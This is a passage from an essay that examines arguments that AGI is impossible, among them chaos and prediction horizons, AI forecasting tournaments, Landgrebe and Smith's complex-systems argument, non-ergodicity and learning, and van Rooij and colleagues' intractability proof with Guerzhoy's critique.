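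This is false in general. Two states of the logistic map can never be more than 1 apart, but the right-hand side of the inequality grows without limit, so the inequality eventually fails for every path. It can also fail at the first step. If the true state is 0.4999 and the agent measures 0.5001, both lead to 0.99999996 and the error disappears. An agent that starts from exactly 0.75 will correctly predict 0.75 forever, because the map leaves that number unchanged. The Lyapunov exponent is an average over a long path and does not guarantee that every error grows at every step.

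If the bound did hold up to the horizon, it would count against Ganguly's conclusion, because the error would have to reach δ by a known time and the agent would need to check only finitely many steps. For a computable rule and predictor on a closed, bounded region, a program can calculate the worst error at each step as accurately as needed, so it could find the horizon except when the worst error exactly equals δ.

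The doubling rule shows that the prediction horizons of some chaotic systems are easy to compute. Suppose the agent knows the rule exactly and measures the starting state to within one billionth. Distances are measured around a circle, so 0.999 is close to 0. The worst error doubles at each step, reaching 0.067 after 26 steps and 0.134 after 27. With a tolerance of 0.1, the horizon is therefore 26 steps.

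Ganguly's proof sketch relies on the halting problem. He argues that the agent would have to simulate the system without limit, and that deciding whether the simulation stays accurate is related to deciding whether a program stops. A proof would need a method for turning any program into a chaotic environment whose prediction horizon reveals whether the program stops, and he does not provide one. A question with infinitely many cases can still be decidable. For example, we can prove that no whole number has a negative square without checking every number.

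The halting problem does reduce to computing an agent's prediction horizon if the environment need not be chaotic. For any program, there is an environment that shows 0 until the program stops and 1 afterwards. An agent that always predicts 0 has an unlimited horizon in this environment if and only if the program runs for ever, so no algorithm can compute the agent's horizon for every such environment. But this result comes entirely from the halting problem. As with Moore's undecidable paths, it would hold even if the agent measured everything perfectly, and it applies equally to a person who always predicts 0.

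Ganguly also appeals to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which is about proofs of consistency, but he does not derive a result about the accuracy of forecasts from it. He says the accuracy claim must be true but unprovable for at least one possible agent, and he does not construct such an agent.

He suggests that language models may make mistakes in long chains of reasoning for similar reasons, though he calls this an illustration and presents no data. The comparison is imperfect because a person or program working through a long proof can check each line and correct a mistake before using it in the next, while an error in a chaotic forecast can't be corrected until a new measurement arrives.

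### Forecasting tournaments

No known equations describe elections, wars or new laws, so nobody can calculate a Lyapunov exponent for them. Forecasters instead give probabilities, which tournaments score once the outcomes are known. Until recently, the best people did better than the best machines. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026), which runs such tournaments, announced that its professional forecasters were still ahead and projected that AI would overtake them by the middle of 2027.

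On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament, for the first time. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, there were hundreds of entrants, and other AIs finished second and fifth. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, its regularly updated set of forecasting questions.

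A tournament has a limited number of questions, so luck affects the ranking. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), written by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares recent tournaments to exhibition matches and does not treat them as proof that the machines are equal to people. Stories about winnings are weaker evidence. *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that one of Preseen's founders used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.9 million on a prediction market in seven months. But millions of people use such markets, and a few would make fortunes by luck.

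The AI systems have an obvious advantage in reading. Preseen's system interpreted election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another. They may be weaker on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that experts in late 2026 still thought AI systems were behind the best people on these questions, where the systems had done significantly worse about a year earlier. This looks like a gap in skill that better systems might close, since chaos does not make conditional questions harder for machines than for people.

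Skilled forecasters can make useful predictions further ahead, even without equations. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found that the best human forecasters, known as superforecasters, could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. The difference presumably came from better use of information, which doesn't seem to require a brain.

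### Whether the horizon separates people from machines

In the horizon formula, the exponent λ depends on the system, ε on the measurements and δ on the purpose of the forecast. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the forecaster is a person or a machine. People have no known way around this limit. They cannot forecast the weather a month ahead by intuition, and they rely on computers to forecast the next ten days. Landgrebe and Smith count chaos among the reasons why nobody could model a mind well enough to build AGI, but chaos limits human forecasters too.

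People manage in a chaotic world largely because they keep observing it. If the harbour master measures the buoy's position to within 10 metres every 24 hours, her error grows to only about 160 metres before she corrects it. Without a new measurement, her forecast would fail after 40 hours, but she never needs to predict that far ahead. A computer with a satellite receiver could track the buoy in the same way.

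## The argument that complex systems cannot be modelled well enough to build AGI

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Landgrebe and Smith argue that engineers would need a mathematical model that predicts how human intelligence behaves before they could build a general intelligence, and that nobody can ever construct one. By contrast, a computer can track a drifting buoy with a simple model, because every new measurement corrects the last forecast. Unlike Penrose, Landgrebe and Smith do not claim that brains use unusual physics. They accept that brains obey the laws of physics, but hold that people can't use those laws to predict what such a complex system will do.

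### The premises

Landgrebe and Smith made an earlier version of the argument in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019). They claimed that an AGI would have to emulate human conversation, and that no program can do this because nobody can model conversation mathematically. Their later book extends the argument to the whole human "neurocognitive system", roughly the brain and nervous system as the source of thought and behaviour.

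1. An AGI would need an intelligence at least comparable to that of people.
2. The only way to engineer such an intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
3. To emulate a system's behaviour in software, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts that behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
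6. Nobody can therefore emulate it in software.
7. AGI is therefore impossible.

The conclusions follow from the premises, so a critic has to reject at least one premise. The second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025) keeps the core argument and adds a chapter on the status of physics.

The book defines AGI by its performance, as a machine that copes about as well as people do with the problems of the world around them. The second premise turns this standard into a requirement to reproduce the human system, and the book argues separately against other routes to AGI.

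Simon (2023), in a review, calls the claim that AI systems cannot adequately model complex systems the linchpin of the book. Three terms determine what it means:

- A logic system is one whose behaviour people can predict with the equations of physics and the rules of logic. Landgrebe and Smith's examples include a nuclear reactor, as long as it stays under control.
- A model is synoptic if engineers can use it to build a system or one of its components, or to emulate its behaviour.
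- A model is adequate for a set of requirements if what engineers build from it meets all of them. The model may be approximate, provided that its errors do not matter for those requirements. A model of a footbridge can ignore the weight of pigeons.

### Seven properties of complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith list seven properties that make a system complex.

1. Evolutionary character: the system gains and loses elements, including new kinds of element. A population of bacteria may acquire a gene that protects it from an antibiotic.
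2. Element-dependent interactions: different kinds of element interact in different ways. Gravity between planets depends only on their masses and distances, but in a living cell an enzyme called a kinase takes a phosphate group from a molecule called ATP and attaches it to a protein, and each of the three has its own role.
3. Force overlay: several of the basic forces of physics act together. In a tall tree, gravity pulls water down while electrical attraction between molecules helps to pull it up.
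4. Non-ergodicity: the average over one long run differs from the average over many parallel runs. Following one vegetarian for fifty years gives a different average diet from surveying a whole city once.
5. Drivenness: an outside supply of energy keeps the system from settling into equilibrium. Soup keeps churning for as long as the burner is on.
6. Context dependence: the boundary between the system and its surroundings keeps changing, and so do the states it can be in. A conversation between two colleagues changes when their manager sits down and joins it.
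7. Chaos: tiny differences grow exponentially, as they do in the weather.

They hold that human intelligence has all seven properties, and in 2024 they added that any one of them is enough to make a system complex. By that standard, a double pendulum is complex because it is chaotic, and so is a laptop, because it runs on energy from outside. Yet people simulate double pendulums and design laptops. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, points out that the book's own examples of systems that cannot be fully analysed mathematically include steam engines and computers, which people have built anyway.

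In *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, Simon reads the claim more charitably, as covering only systems with all seven properties. He still finds that a lack of exact solutions often does little harm. No general formula gives the paths of three or more bodies that attract one another, but NASA collected samples from an asteroid 200 million miles away and crashed a spacecraft into another asteroid to change its course.

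The list of properties that define a complex system has also changed. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) name six properties, leave out chaos, and count all of nature as complex, whether living or not. By that definition, the air around a wing is a complex system too, but aircraft designers can model it well enough to build aeroplanes. These properties make modelling harder, but whether they make it impossible depends on what the model is for.

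### Whether a computer can model only logic systems

The book also gives a short argument that, if correct, would rule out adequate models of complex systems for any purpose. Any program combines the basic functions from which Alonzo Church built all computable functions. Landgrebe and Smith claim that a model made from these functions is always a model of a logic system, even when people use it to approximate a complex system. When the program runs, it becomes a process inside the computer, which is itself a logic system and not part of the complex system outside.

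Simon replies that this confuses two kinds of model. A model boat in a tank has to share some physical properties with a real boat because it works by floating, but a mathematical model need not resemble what it describes. A weather program, for example, models the atmosphere using only logical operations on numbers. So we cannot infer what a computer's programs can describe from the fact that the computer is a logic system.

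His counterexample is the Game of Life, which is an irreducible process on a grid of cells, yet any laptop can run it. He takes it as a sign that a program with simple rules can itself be complex.

Landgrebe and Smith answered in 2024, when the journal *Cosmos + Taxis* published a symposium on their book. They said that the output of such programs only resembles some of the output of a complex system, and compared it to Penrose's tilings, patterns that never repeat although simple rules generate them. In their view, ChatGPT's output also resembles that of a human intelligence to some extent, but this doesn't make ChatGPT a complex system.

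They have a point about the Game of Life, which lacks several of the seven properties because it has no energy supply and no forces. But Simon asked whether a logic system can model a complex system, and their reply that it cannot be one does not answer him. If an AGI only has to perform as well as people, what matters is its output. Simulating a storm does not make anyone wet, but Rapaport thinks cognition is more like calculation, where a simulation gives the real answer, so an emulation of cognition could be real cognition. The fact that computers are logic systems therefore does not settle how closely a program's output can resemble a person's, which has to be investigated.

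### The coping argument

Simon reconstructs two longer arguments from Landgrebe and Smith's work and traces one to their *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence* (2021).

1. Some complex systems have no adequate and synoptic computational model.
2. People cope.
3. If brains were computers, people could cope only by having such models of some of the complex systems around them.
4. Brains are therefore not computers.

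Simon objects that "cope" must mean the same thing throughout the argument, and that no single meaning makes both the second and third premises true. It could mean doing as well as someone with adequate models of the weather, the markets and other people, who could predict these things and use the predictions to control much of what happened to her. Nobody can do that. People pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella because they don't know what the weather will be. Most investors fail to beat the stock market, and voters elect con men by mistake.

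If coping instead means getting by as well as people do, it does not seem to require full models. People rely on habits, rough statistics and rules of thumb, and a computer can follow a rule of thumb. For example, a traveller can pack for both sun and rain without modelling the atmosphere. People also change their surroundings to make problems easier, as when they put up street signs so that visitors don't have to learn a town's layout.

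Simon adds that complexity alone does not help anything survive. A hurricane is complex and chaotic, but it dissipates within weeks. An animal has to control its internal processes for a purpose, and he finds it hard to think of a better way to do that than computation.

Landgrebe and Smith say that they did not make the coping argument in their book, partly because it assumes that people live in an environmental niche. They say that other animals do, but that people can apply their intelligence to any subject, at any place and time. They agree that the argument is flawed and invite Simon to repair it by giving up the idea that the brain is some sort of computer. They also call its first premise false, which must be a slip, since that premise is the central claim of their book.

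Landgrebe and Smith say that people evolved to cope with surroundings full of overlapping, changing complex systems. In their 2026 paper, they write that nobody can model non-ergodic processes mathematically, but that a brain can respond to them adequately without preparation. They call this ability intelligence.

This argument keeps much of the coping argument and is open to much the same objection. If a brain responds well to things nobody has modelled, then responding well does not require a model of them, and a machine might not need one either. A robot vacuum cleaner gets round a chair its makers never saw by turning when it bumps into a leg. The robot is far from generally intelligent, but not because it lacks a complete model of the living room. Landgrebe and Smith therefore need another reason why machines could not do what people do, and theirs is that engineers would have to model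 the brain itself.

### The emulation argument

Simon's other reconstruction concerns that model.

1. Some complex systems have no adequate and synoptic computational model.
2. Brains are among these systems.
3. Without such a model, nobody can emulate a brain closely enough in software.
4. If nobody can emulate a brain closely enough in software, brains are not computers.
5. Brains are therefore not computers.

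He grants that brains may be this complex, since some experiments suggest that activity in the cortex is chaotic or weakly chaotic. He objects to the words "closely enough", which could refer to a particular brain or to brains in general.

An emulation of a particular person has to make every choice she would make. That may well be impossible when she chooses between equally attractive options, because a tiny difference could change her decision. But this failure would not show that her brain isn't a computer. An artificial neural network is certainly a computation, and nobody can copy one exactly without knowing its weights.

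If the aim is to make another intelligence of the same general kind as a human's, the emulation does not have to match any particular person's choices. Forecasters cannot tell which houses a particular hurricane will hit, but they can simulate a typical hurricane. Similarly, a program might be a typical human-level intelligence without being a copy of anybody. Rapaport also argues that human intelligence covers a range, and that an AGI only has to fall somewhere within it.

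A sceptic might insist that a machine's behaviour would always differ in some way from people's. Simon compares this to popular music in the 1980s. The SP-1200, a drum machine and sampler, could place beats only at fixed intervals, so it could not reproduce all of a human drummer's small variations in timing. Musicians used it to make records that sounded mechanical but were still music. To argue that artificial intelligence would not be intelligence, the sceptic has to show that the missing details are what make people intelligent. In their 2024 reply, Landgrebe and Smith did not address this distinction between copying one brain and making another of the same kind.

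### Whether an approximation is enough

Rapaport makes a similar objection from an engineering perspective. He quotes the book's claims that "inexact predictions are insufficient" for an AGI that replaces people in complex tasks, and that self-driving cars need the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof provides. But human drivers offer no such proof, and a self-driving car could cause some accidents that no person would cause and still have fewer serious accidents in total. Landgrebe and Smith also mention a machine that responds to a cry for help with a routine question, or fails to understand a pun, and Rapaport replies that people do both.

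He concludes that by an "adequate" model they mean a perfect one. They deny this, and complain that he uses "perfect" and related words 33 times. Their definition supports them, because it allows any error that does not matter for the requirements. But it also weakens their argument. If the requirement is only to do about as well as people, an adequate model may contain errors about as serious as the ones people make, and the difficulty of modelling a brain exactly is no longer much of an objection.

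Turbulence is a good test of this argument. It is among the simplest complex systems, and Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody can model it well enough to compute its flows. Rapaport asked what it has to do with cognition. They replied that the blood vessels supplying the neurons are full of turbulence, and that electric currents spread through the brain in a way that resembles it. The air that a fan blows over a laptop's processor is also turbulent, and the processor would overheat without it. The laptop's designers need to know roughly how much heat the air carries away, but the path of each swirl doesn't affect what the laptop computes. Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that the details of the brain's turbulence affect what a person thinks. The evidence that the cortex relies mainly on firing rates and averages out its noise suggests that many fine details do not.

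Rapaport also thinks incomplete models may be an advantage. He cites the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who argued in 1985 that every model has to leave out most of the world, because an agent that attended to everything could never act. Animals' senses discard most of what reaches them for the same reason.

Landgrebe and Smith's best reply is that nobody can yet produce even a rough emulation. They give the example of a parrot that meets a new problem while looking for food and solves it at once, without trial and error. They say people do not understand how the parrot does this, so nobody knows how to emulate it, even roughly. This reply would be decisive if people could build only what they understood.

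### Whether engineers need a predictive model

In a review of the book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, the computer scientist Walid Saba (2022) calls its argument perhaps the strongest ever made against AGI. But he thinks that people can build systems they cannot model. His example is LISP programs that rewrite themselves while they run. He says that nobody can model their behaviour mathematically because of the halting problem, but they still run on ordinary computers.

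He overstates this a little, because the program's text and input already determine each step. But nobody has a general method of predicting where such programs will end up, which is enough for his purpose.

Landgrebe and Smith could reply that it is easy to write an unpredictable program and hard to write one that reliably does what its makers want. In 2024 they stated that engineers can build something to meet given requirements only if a mathematical model lets them predict that it will. But they made an exception in the same reply, when answering two other contributors to the symposium, Stefan Schulz and Janna Hastings, who had doubted that every machine needs a mathematical model of its behaviour. Landgrebe and Smith answered that there must be some way to test a machine, but it need not be mathematical, and that nobody has a mathematical model of how friction on the tyres slows a car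 or an aeroplane.

This exception is large, because if tests can replace a predictive model when a company makes tyres, they might also do so when it makes an AGI. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that next year's roads will be much like those on which the company tested its tyres, while an AGI will meet situations unlike any in its tests. This is their argument from non-ergodicity, which concerns how far past results extend to the future. It does not support the claim that engineers need a model before they build.

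Neural networks test that claim more directly. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, describe how developers produce a language model. In outline, it works like this:

1. The network starts with random weights. It receives a passage of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word.
2. A formula called the loss function measures how badly it did. A common choice is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the word that actually came next. If p is 0.1, the loss is about 2.3, and if p is 0.5, it is about 0.7.
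3. An algorithm calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the loss, and changes all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it.
4. The computer repeats this with other passages, a huge number of times.

No one at any stage writes equations for the brains of the people who wrote the text, or predicts what weights will result. Landgrebe and Smith call the product "implicit" mathematics, as opposed to the explicit kind that a mathematician constructs by thinking. Landgrebe has compared designing such networks to alchemy, because developers try different data and architectures until something works.

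The book itself describes a similar case, AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. Landgrebe and Smith write that the software played against itself and generated strategies that were not in the examples it was given. The engineers therefore built a player stronger than any person without a model of how it would play. Landgrebe and Smith think this works only for narrow tasks such as games, where fixed rules determine everything that can happen.

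The premise that engineers need a predictive model is false if it means that they must have the model before they build, because developers of neural networks already build them without one. If the trained network itself counts as the model, the premise is true of every program and so rules none out. The argument then depends on whether training can produce a good enough network, which Landgrebe and Smith deny. They say that people cannot create a complete mathematical model of a complex system, either by thinking or with optimization algorithms.

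One of their reasons is that nobody could collect enough example conversations to train a machine on, because after very few exchanges there are more possible conversations than stars in the galaxy. With ten plausible replies at each turn, twelve turns give a trillion possible conversations. But children learn to talk after hearing a tiny fraction of what people might say to them, so at least one kind of learner can learn without hearing most of the possibilities.

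Landgrebe and Smith also accept that intelligence can arise without anyone modelling it. Evolution produced it over billions of years, and they remark that people create it without mathematics whenever they have children. They deny that engineers could reproduce evolution artificially, because a machine keeps the phase space its designers gave it, while evolving systems acquire new kinds of state. A computer's memory does have a fixed set of possible states, but that set contains every program that would fit in the memory, including programs nobody has thought of, so a fixed phase space does not prevent a search from finding something new.

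### The reply to the physical simulation argument

Some defenders of AGI argue from physics alone. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computer operating by finite means can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. This is a version of the physical Church–Turing thesis, often called the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. Deutsch had a quantum computer in mind, because he showed that a Turing machine could not simulate quantum systems in the strict sense he intended. Landgrebe and Smith set out the argument in three steps:

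1. A human brain is a finite physical system.
2. Physical laws govern how it changes. In quantum mechanics, the state of an isolated system at time t is e^(−iHt/ħ) applied to its state at the start. Here H, the Hamiltonian, describes the energies of the particles and the forces between them.
3. By Deutsch's principle, a universal quantum computer can simulate this change to any accuracy. Nothing in principle therefore prevents a computer from simulating a brain.

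Landgrebe and Smith give three answers. The first is that the principle is an unproved conjecture about nature, and that modern physics does not support it because physical models are very incomplete and mostly fit only artificial or highly idealized settings. An unproved principle can't prove that AGI is possible. But Landgrebe and Smith claim that AGI is impossible, and the lack of a proof that it is possible is not enough to show that.

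Their second answer is that people cannot obtain the equations, parameters and initial conditions of a complex system. This is an important concession, because it leaves open whether the dynamics would be computable if people knew them. To model a brain, one would have to specify the Hamiltonian and the quantum state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles, as well as the surroundings with which they constantly exchange energy and information.

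Nobody will copy a particular brain particle by particle, because its quantum state would take too many numbers to write out. The general quantum state of only 300 particles, each with two basic states, takes 2³⁰⁰ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. But intelligence does not seem to depend on such an exact state, since people can still add even though their brains are never in the same quantum state twice.

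Landgrebe and Smith argue that intelligent behaviour needs the whole system to function, because even partial disturbances, such as drug intoxication, impair it. This shows that some changes to the brain matter a great deal, but not that all do, since people still think well despite many small changes in temperature, blood sugar and the positions of their molecules. A simulation could presumably leave out whatever a brain tolerates losing, though nobody knows how much that is.

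The third answer is that even an exact simulation of one brain would not be a predictive model of an open environment. It would follow a single path of a non-ergodic system and would be no better at forecasting than the original. This is true, but it is not an objection to AGI, because the person being simulated could not predict next month's weather either. If she could talk, learn a trade and find her way round a strange town, an exact simulation with suitable cameras and limbs could too, and it would be an AGI by Landgrebe and Smith's own definition.

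### Whether "impossible" still follows

Landgrebe and Smith distinguish three kinds of impossibility. Something is technically impossible if present technology cannot do it, and physically impossible if it would break a law of physics. It is mathematically impossible if mathematics alone rules out a solution, as with an algorithm for the halting problem. They say they mainly use "impossible" in the mathematical sense.

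In 2026, Landgrebe and Smith conceded that a complex system could be computable for someone who knew its equations and starting state, and that the obstacle is the "in-practice unobtainability" of the models. The halting problem, by contrast, remains unsolvable even for someone who knows everything about the programs. Not being able to measure 10²⁶ particles is a technical or physical limit. In the same paper they describe their claim as "modal and universal", meaning that no machine will ever achieve AGI, and a practical difficulty is not enough to establish that.

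Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody has such models and, because human mathematics is limited, that nobody ever will. Their book quotes no theorem to support this limit. They write that the necessary advance would have to go further than the invention of calculus, and that physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg concluded that it would never come. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority, and Saba remarks that "never" is a very long time. In their 2024 reply, Landgrebe and Smith added that people's mathematical skills extend only to regularities, so the limit lies in the foundations of those skills, which they think are almost certainly biological. This hypothesis about human psychology might be true, but biologists would have to test it, and it would not obviously apply to a computer's search.

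Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. Rapaport finds the comparison misleading and quotes the AGI researchers Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel, who think well-established laws rule out perpetual motion but regard AGI as a very hard engineering problem. A patent examiner can reject a perpetual motion machine without studying the drawings, because it would violate the conservation of energy. No comparable law forbids a physical object from having general intelligence, since every human brain has it.

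## Whether learning from data can succeed where explicit models fail

Developers train language models without equations describing the people who wrote the training text, so the lack of an explicit model of the mind does not by itself rule out AGI. Landgrebe and Smith argue that learning from data will still fail, because people and their surroundings are non-ergodic and past examples therefore cannot prepare a machine for the future.

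### Ergodicity and a losing gamble

A process is ergodic if its average over one long run equals its average over many parallel runs. Suppose flies live in a house with two rooms of equal size, one at 15 degrees and the other at 25. If the door between the rooms is open, each fly spends about half its life in each room, so its long-run average temperature is 20 degrees, which is also the average for all the flies at any moment. If the door is shut with half the flies on each side, the average for all the flies is still 20 degrees, but each fly's own average is either 15 or 25.

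The mathematical definition of ergodicity applies to systems whose overall statistics stay the same over time. Such a system is ergodic if there is no way to divide its states into two regions, each with a probability above zero, so that no path ever crosses from one to the other. In 1931 the mathematician George Birkhoff proved that almost every path in an ergodic system has the same long-run averages.

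Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters. A gambler stakes everything she has on each toss of a fair coin. Heads multiplies her wealth by 1.5, and tails multiplies it by 0.6. If she starts with £100, the four equally likely results after two tosses are £225, £90, £90 and £36. The average is £110.25, a gain of 5 per cent a toss, but three of the four results are losses.

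In a long run of tosses, about half are heads. Each pair of one head and one tail multiplies her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so she typically loses about 5 per cent a toss. After 100 tosses, the average over a huge crowd of gamblers would be about £13,150, while a typical gambler would have 52 pence. The average is high only because a few gamblers win enormous sums.

Her wealth is non-ergodic, but the gamble is easy to learn. Anyone who watches a few hundred tosses can see both multipliers and estimate how often each occurs. She could then work out that staking only a quarter of her wealth each time would typically increase it by about 0.6 per cent a toss. A program could learn this too. Landgrebe and Smith warn that the example does not generalise to real complex systems, because nobody can model their behaviour as a set of recurring patterns. That would make the lack of recurring patterns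 the obstacle to learning, and a non-ergodic process can still have such patterns.

### From non-ergodic to unlearnable

Their argument against machine learning runs roughly as follows.

1. Training adjusts a network until its average error on a set of examples is small.
2. With enough examples, a small error in training guarantees a small error later, but only if the later cases come from the same distribution. This means that each kind of case is as likely as it was before.
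3. Human intelligence and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so the later cases always come from a different distribution.
4. A small error in training therefore guarantees nothing about later performance.
5. Machines will therefore be unable to cope with anything that is absent from their training data.

Step 2 is standard statistics. Step 3 wrongly assumes that a non-ergodic process has a changing distribution. Suppose a bag holds two coins with different biases, and we draw one at random and flip it repeatedly. The distribution stays the same from flip to flip, but the process is non-ergodic because the long-run share of heads depends on which coin we drew.

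One coin lands heads 20 per cent of the time and another 80 per cent. If we draw one at random and toss it for ever, the process is non-ergodic, because the long-run share of heads in any single run is either 0.2 or 0.8, while the average over many runs is 0.5. If the first 20 tosses include 16 heads, the probability of that exact sequence is 0.8¹⁶ × 0.2⁴ with the coin that favours heads and 0.2¹⁶ × 0.8⁴ with the other. The first probability is 4¹² times the second, so the odds are about 17 million to one that we drew the coin that favours heads.

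A network trained on records of many earlier draws could learn to identify the coin from its tosses. Each new draw produces another record from the same distribution, so the guarantee in step 2 applies even though the process is non-ergodic. A program that ignored the tosses so far could only assign heads a probability of one half. The bag is typical of a broad class, because mathematicians have proved that any process whose statistics do not change over time is a mixture of ergodic processes, and that a long enough stretch of one run shows which of them produced it.

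A distribution can also change when each process is ergodic. Suppose a program has seen only the coin that favours heads, and somebody swaps it for the other one. Each coin is ergodic on its own, but the program will predict badly until it adjusts. Statisticians call this distribution shift, and it is a serious problem for machine learning. Landgrebe and Smith may well be right that it occurs everywhere in human life, where new laws, new slang and new diseases keep appearing.

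Step 5 then treats the lack of a guarantee as certain failure. Suppose a network learns to add from pairs of numbers below 1,000 and then has to add numbers above a million. The two ranges do not overlap, so the guarantee does not apply. The network will fail if it has stored a table of sums, but it will succeed if it has learned to add digit by digit and carry. The only way to find out which it has done is to examine the network or test it.

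People have no guarantee either. Someone who has driven only in Britain cannot be certain of coping in France, but most British drivers manage, because almost everything except the side of the road stays the same. Landgrebe and Smith also ask whether learning systems can acquire models that stay reliable while the distribution keeps changing, and are confident that the answer is no. Their argument from non-ergodicity does not establish this, because the answer depends on how much stays the same and whether the system has learned it.

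### What networks can represent

Defenders of neural networks often appeal to the universal approximation theorem. George Cybenko proved a version of it in 1989, as did Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White. Take any continuous function f on a closed, bounded region, and choose any error ε above zero. There is then a network with a single hidden layer,

g(x) = C σ(Ax + b),

whose output differs from f(x) by less than ε everywhere in the region. Here x is the list of inputs, and A, b and C contain the numbers that the network learns. Each hidden unit applies the same continuous function σ, which can be any that is not a polynomial.

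A common choice of σ is an S-shaped curve. With large enough weights, a hidden unit acts almost like a switch that turns on at a chosen point, and many switches together make a staircase. A staircase with 100 steps can follow x² between 0 and 1 to within about 0.01, and more steps bring it closer.

Landgrebe and Smith accept that the ability to represent functions is not the bottleneck. They rightly add that the theorem does not show that training will find the right weights. It also does not guarantee that the network will be a reasonable size. A staircase with 100 steps in each direction needs 100 blocks for one input but 10²⁰ for ten. Finally, the theorem does not apply outside the chosen region. At x = 5, for example, the staircase for x² is still at about 1 instead of 25.

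They also object that the theorem assumes a fixed function, which may not exist when a process is non-ergodic. But a non-ergodic process can have one. In the two-coin example, the probability of heads on the next toss is a fixed function of the tosses so far. What a person does next also depends on her history, and a function that takes this history as an input can stay the same while her behaviour changes. It is harder to say whether anyone could learn such a function with the data and computation available to them.

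### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to have proved that learning from data cannot feasibly produce a program that behaves as people do. They grant that human thought is a form of computation, so such a program must exist, and they even allow that it could run quickly. Their claim is that finding the program is intractable, not that it is noncomputable.

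They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to find such a program by learning from examples. Each example is a situation paired with something that people might do in it. Her conditions are far better than any real engineer's:

- Her data contain no errors and no bias.
- She can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet.
- Her method needs only a modest chance of success.
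- The program it finds needs to choose human-like behaviour only slightly more often than chance.

If 5 out of 100 possible behaviours are appropriate in each situation, a program that chooses at random is right 5 per cent of the time. Dr Ingenia's program has to beat that rate by a margin that may shrink, but not too fast, as situations become more complex.

Van Rooij and colleagues call this task AI-by-Learning. Their proof relies on another problem, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 to be intractable. In that problem, the data are strings of bits, each with a label of 0 or 1. The problem is to determine whether a short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, given that one of the two is true.

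1. Suppose that there is a fast method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Give it Hirahara's data, with the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Test the program that it produces on new examples. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If a perfect program exists, the best program found will almost certainly do noticeably better than guessing. If there is no perfect program, no short program can do so.
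5. The test therefore solves Hirahara's problem quickly, which contradicts his result. So there is no fast method for AI-by-Learning.

"Intractable" here means NP-hard. A fast method for solving an NP-hard problem would also give us a fast way to find the delivery van's shortest route. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that learning human behaviour will need astronomical amounts of time and data as situations approach real-life complexity. They therefore argue that any system engineers build in the next few decades will be a "decoy", however human it seems, and that people who find an AI very human-like have not tested it critically enough.

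### The assumption about the data

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Michael Guerzhoy (2024) identifies a gap at step 2. Dr Ingenia's method has to learn from examples of human behaviour, but the proof uses Hirahara's data, which can come from any source that a fast program could imitate. A method might learn human behaviour well and still fail on those data. He points out that the proof therefore shows only that no fast method can learn every function that a fast program can compute. Computer scientists have known something like this since the 1980s.

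He shows how serious the gap is by applying the proof to other tasks. Nothing in its mathematics refers to people, so one could replace human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by what they show. The proof would then show that no machine can feasibly learn to label those photographs, though neural networks have done this well since 2012. It would also rule out feasibly learning to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale, which is trivial.

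Individual cases of an intractable problem can be easy. If all the van's addresses lie along one straight road, for example, the driver just has to go from one end to the other. To prove their claim, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases. They say their result is a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task because Dr Ingenia works under ideal conditions. Guerzhoy replies that they also made her task harder in one respect, by requiring her method to work whatever the source of the data.

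Some data sources cannot be learned by any fast algorithm, if standard assumptions in computer science are correct. *The subset parity learning problem*, a forum post, describes a game in which one player chooses a secret circuit at random and the other, who sees only its inputs and outputs, cannot reliably learn its behavior in a reasonable time. Fortnow (2026), in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, mentions an older result by Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant that a general method for learning circuits would break cryptography.

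A defender of the theorem could look for similar secrets in human behaviour. For example, a person with pencil and paper can encrypt a message with a list of random digits that she uses only once, and no learner can predict the encrypted message without the list. Guerzhoy considers this case but finds it unnatural to hide the list and then ask a machine for a prediction that a human colleague couldn't make either. If the data included the person's working, the task might become easy.

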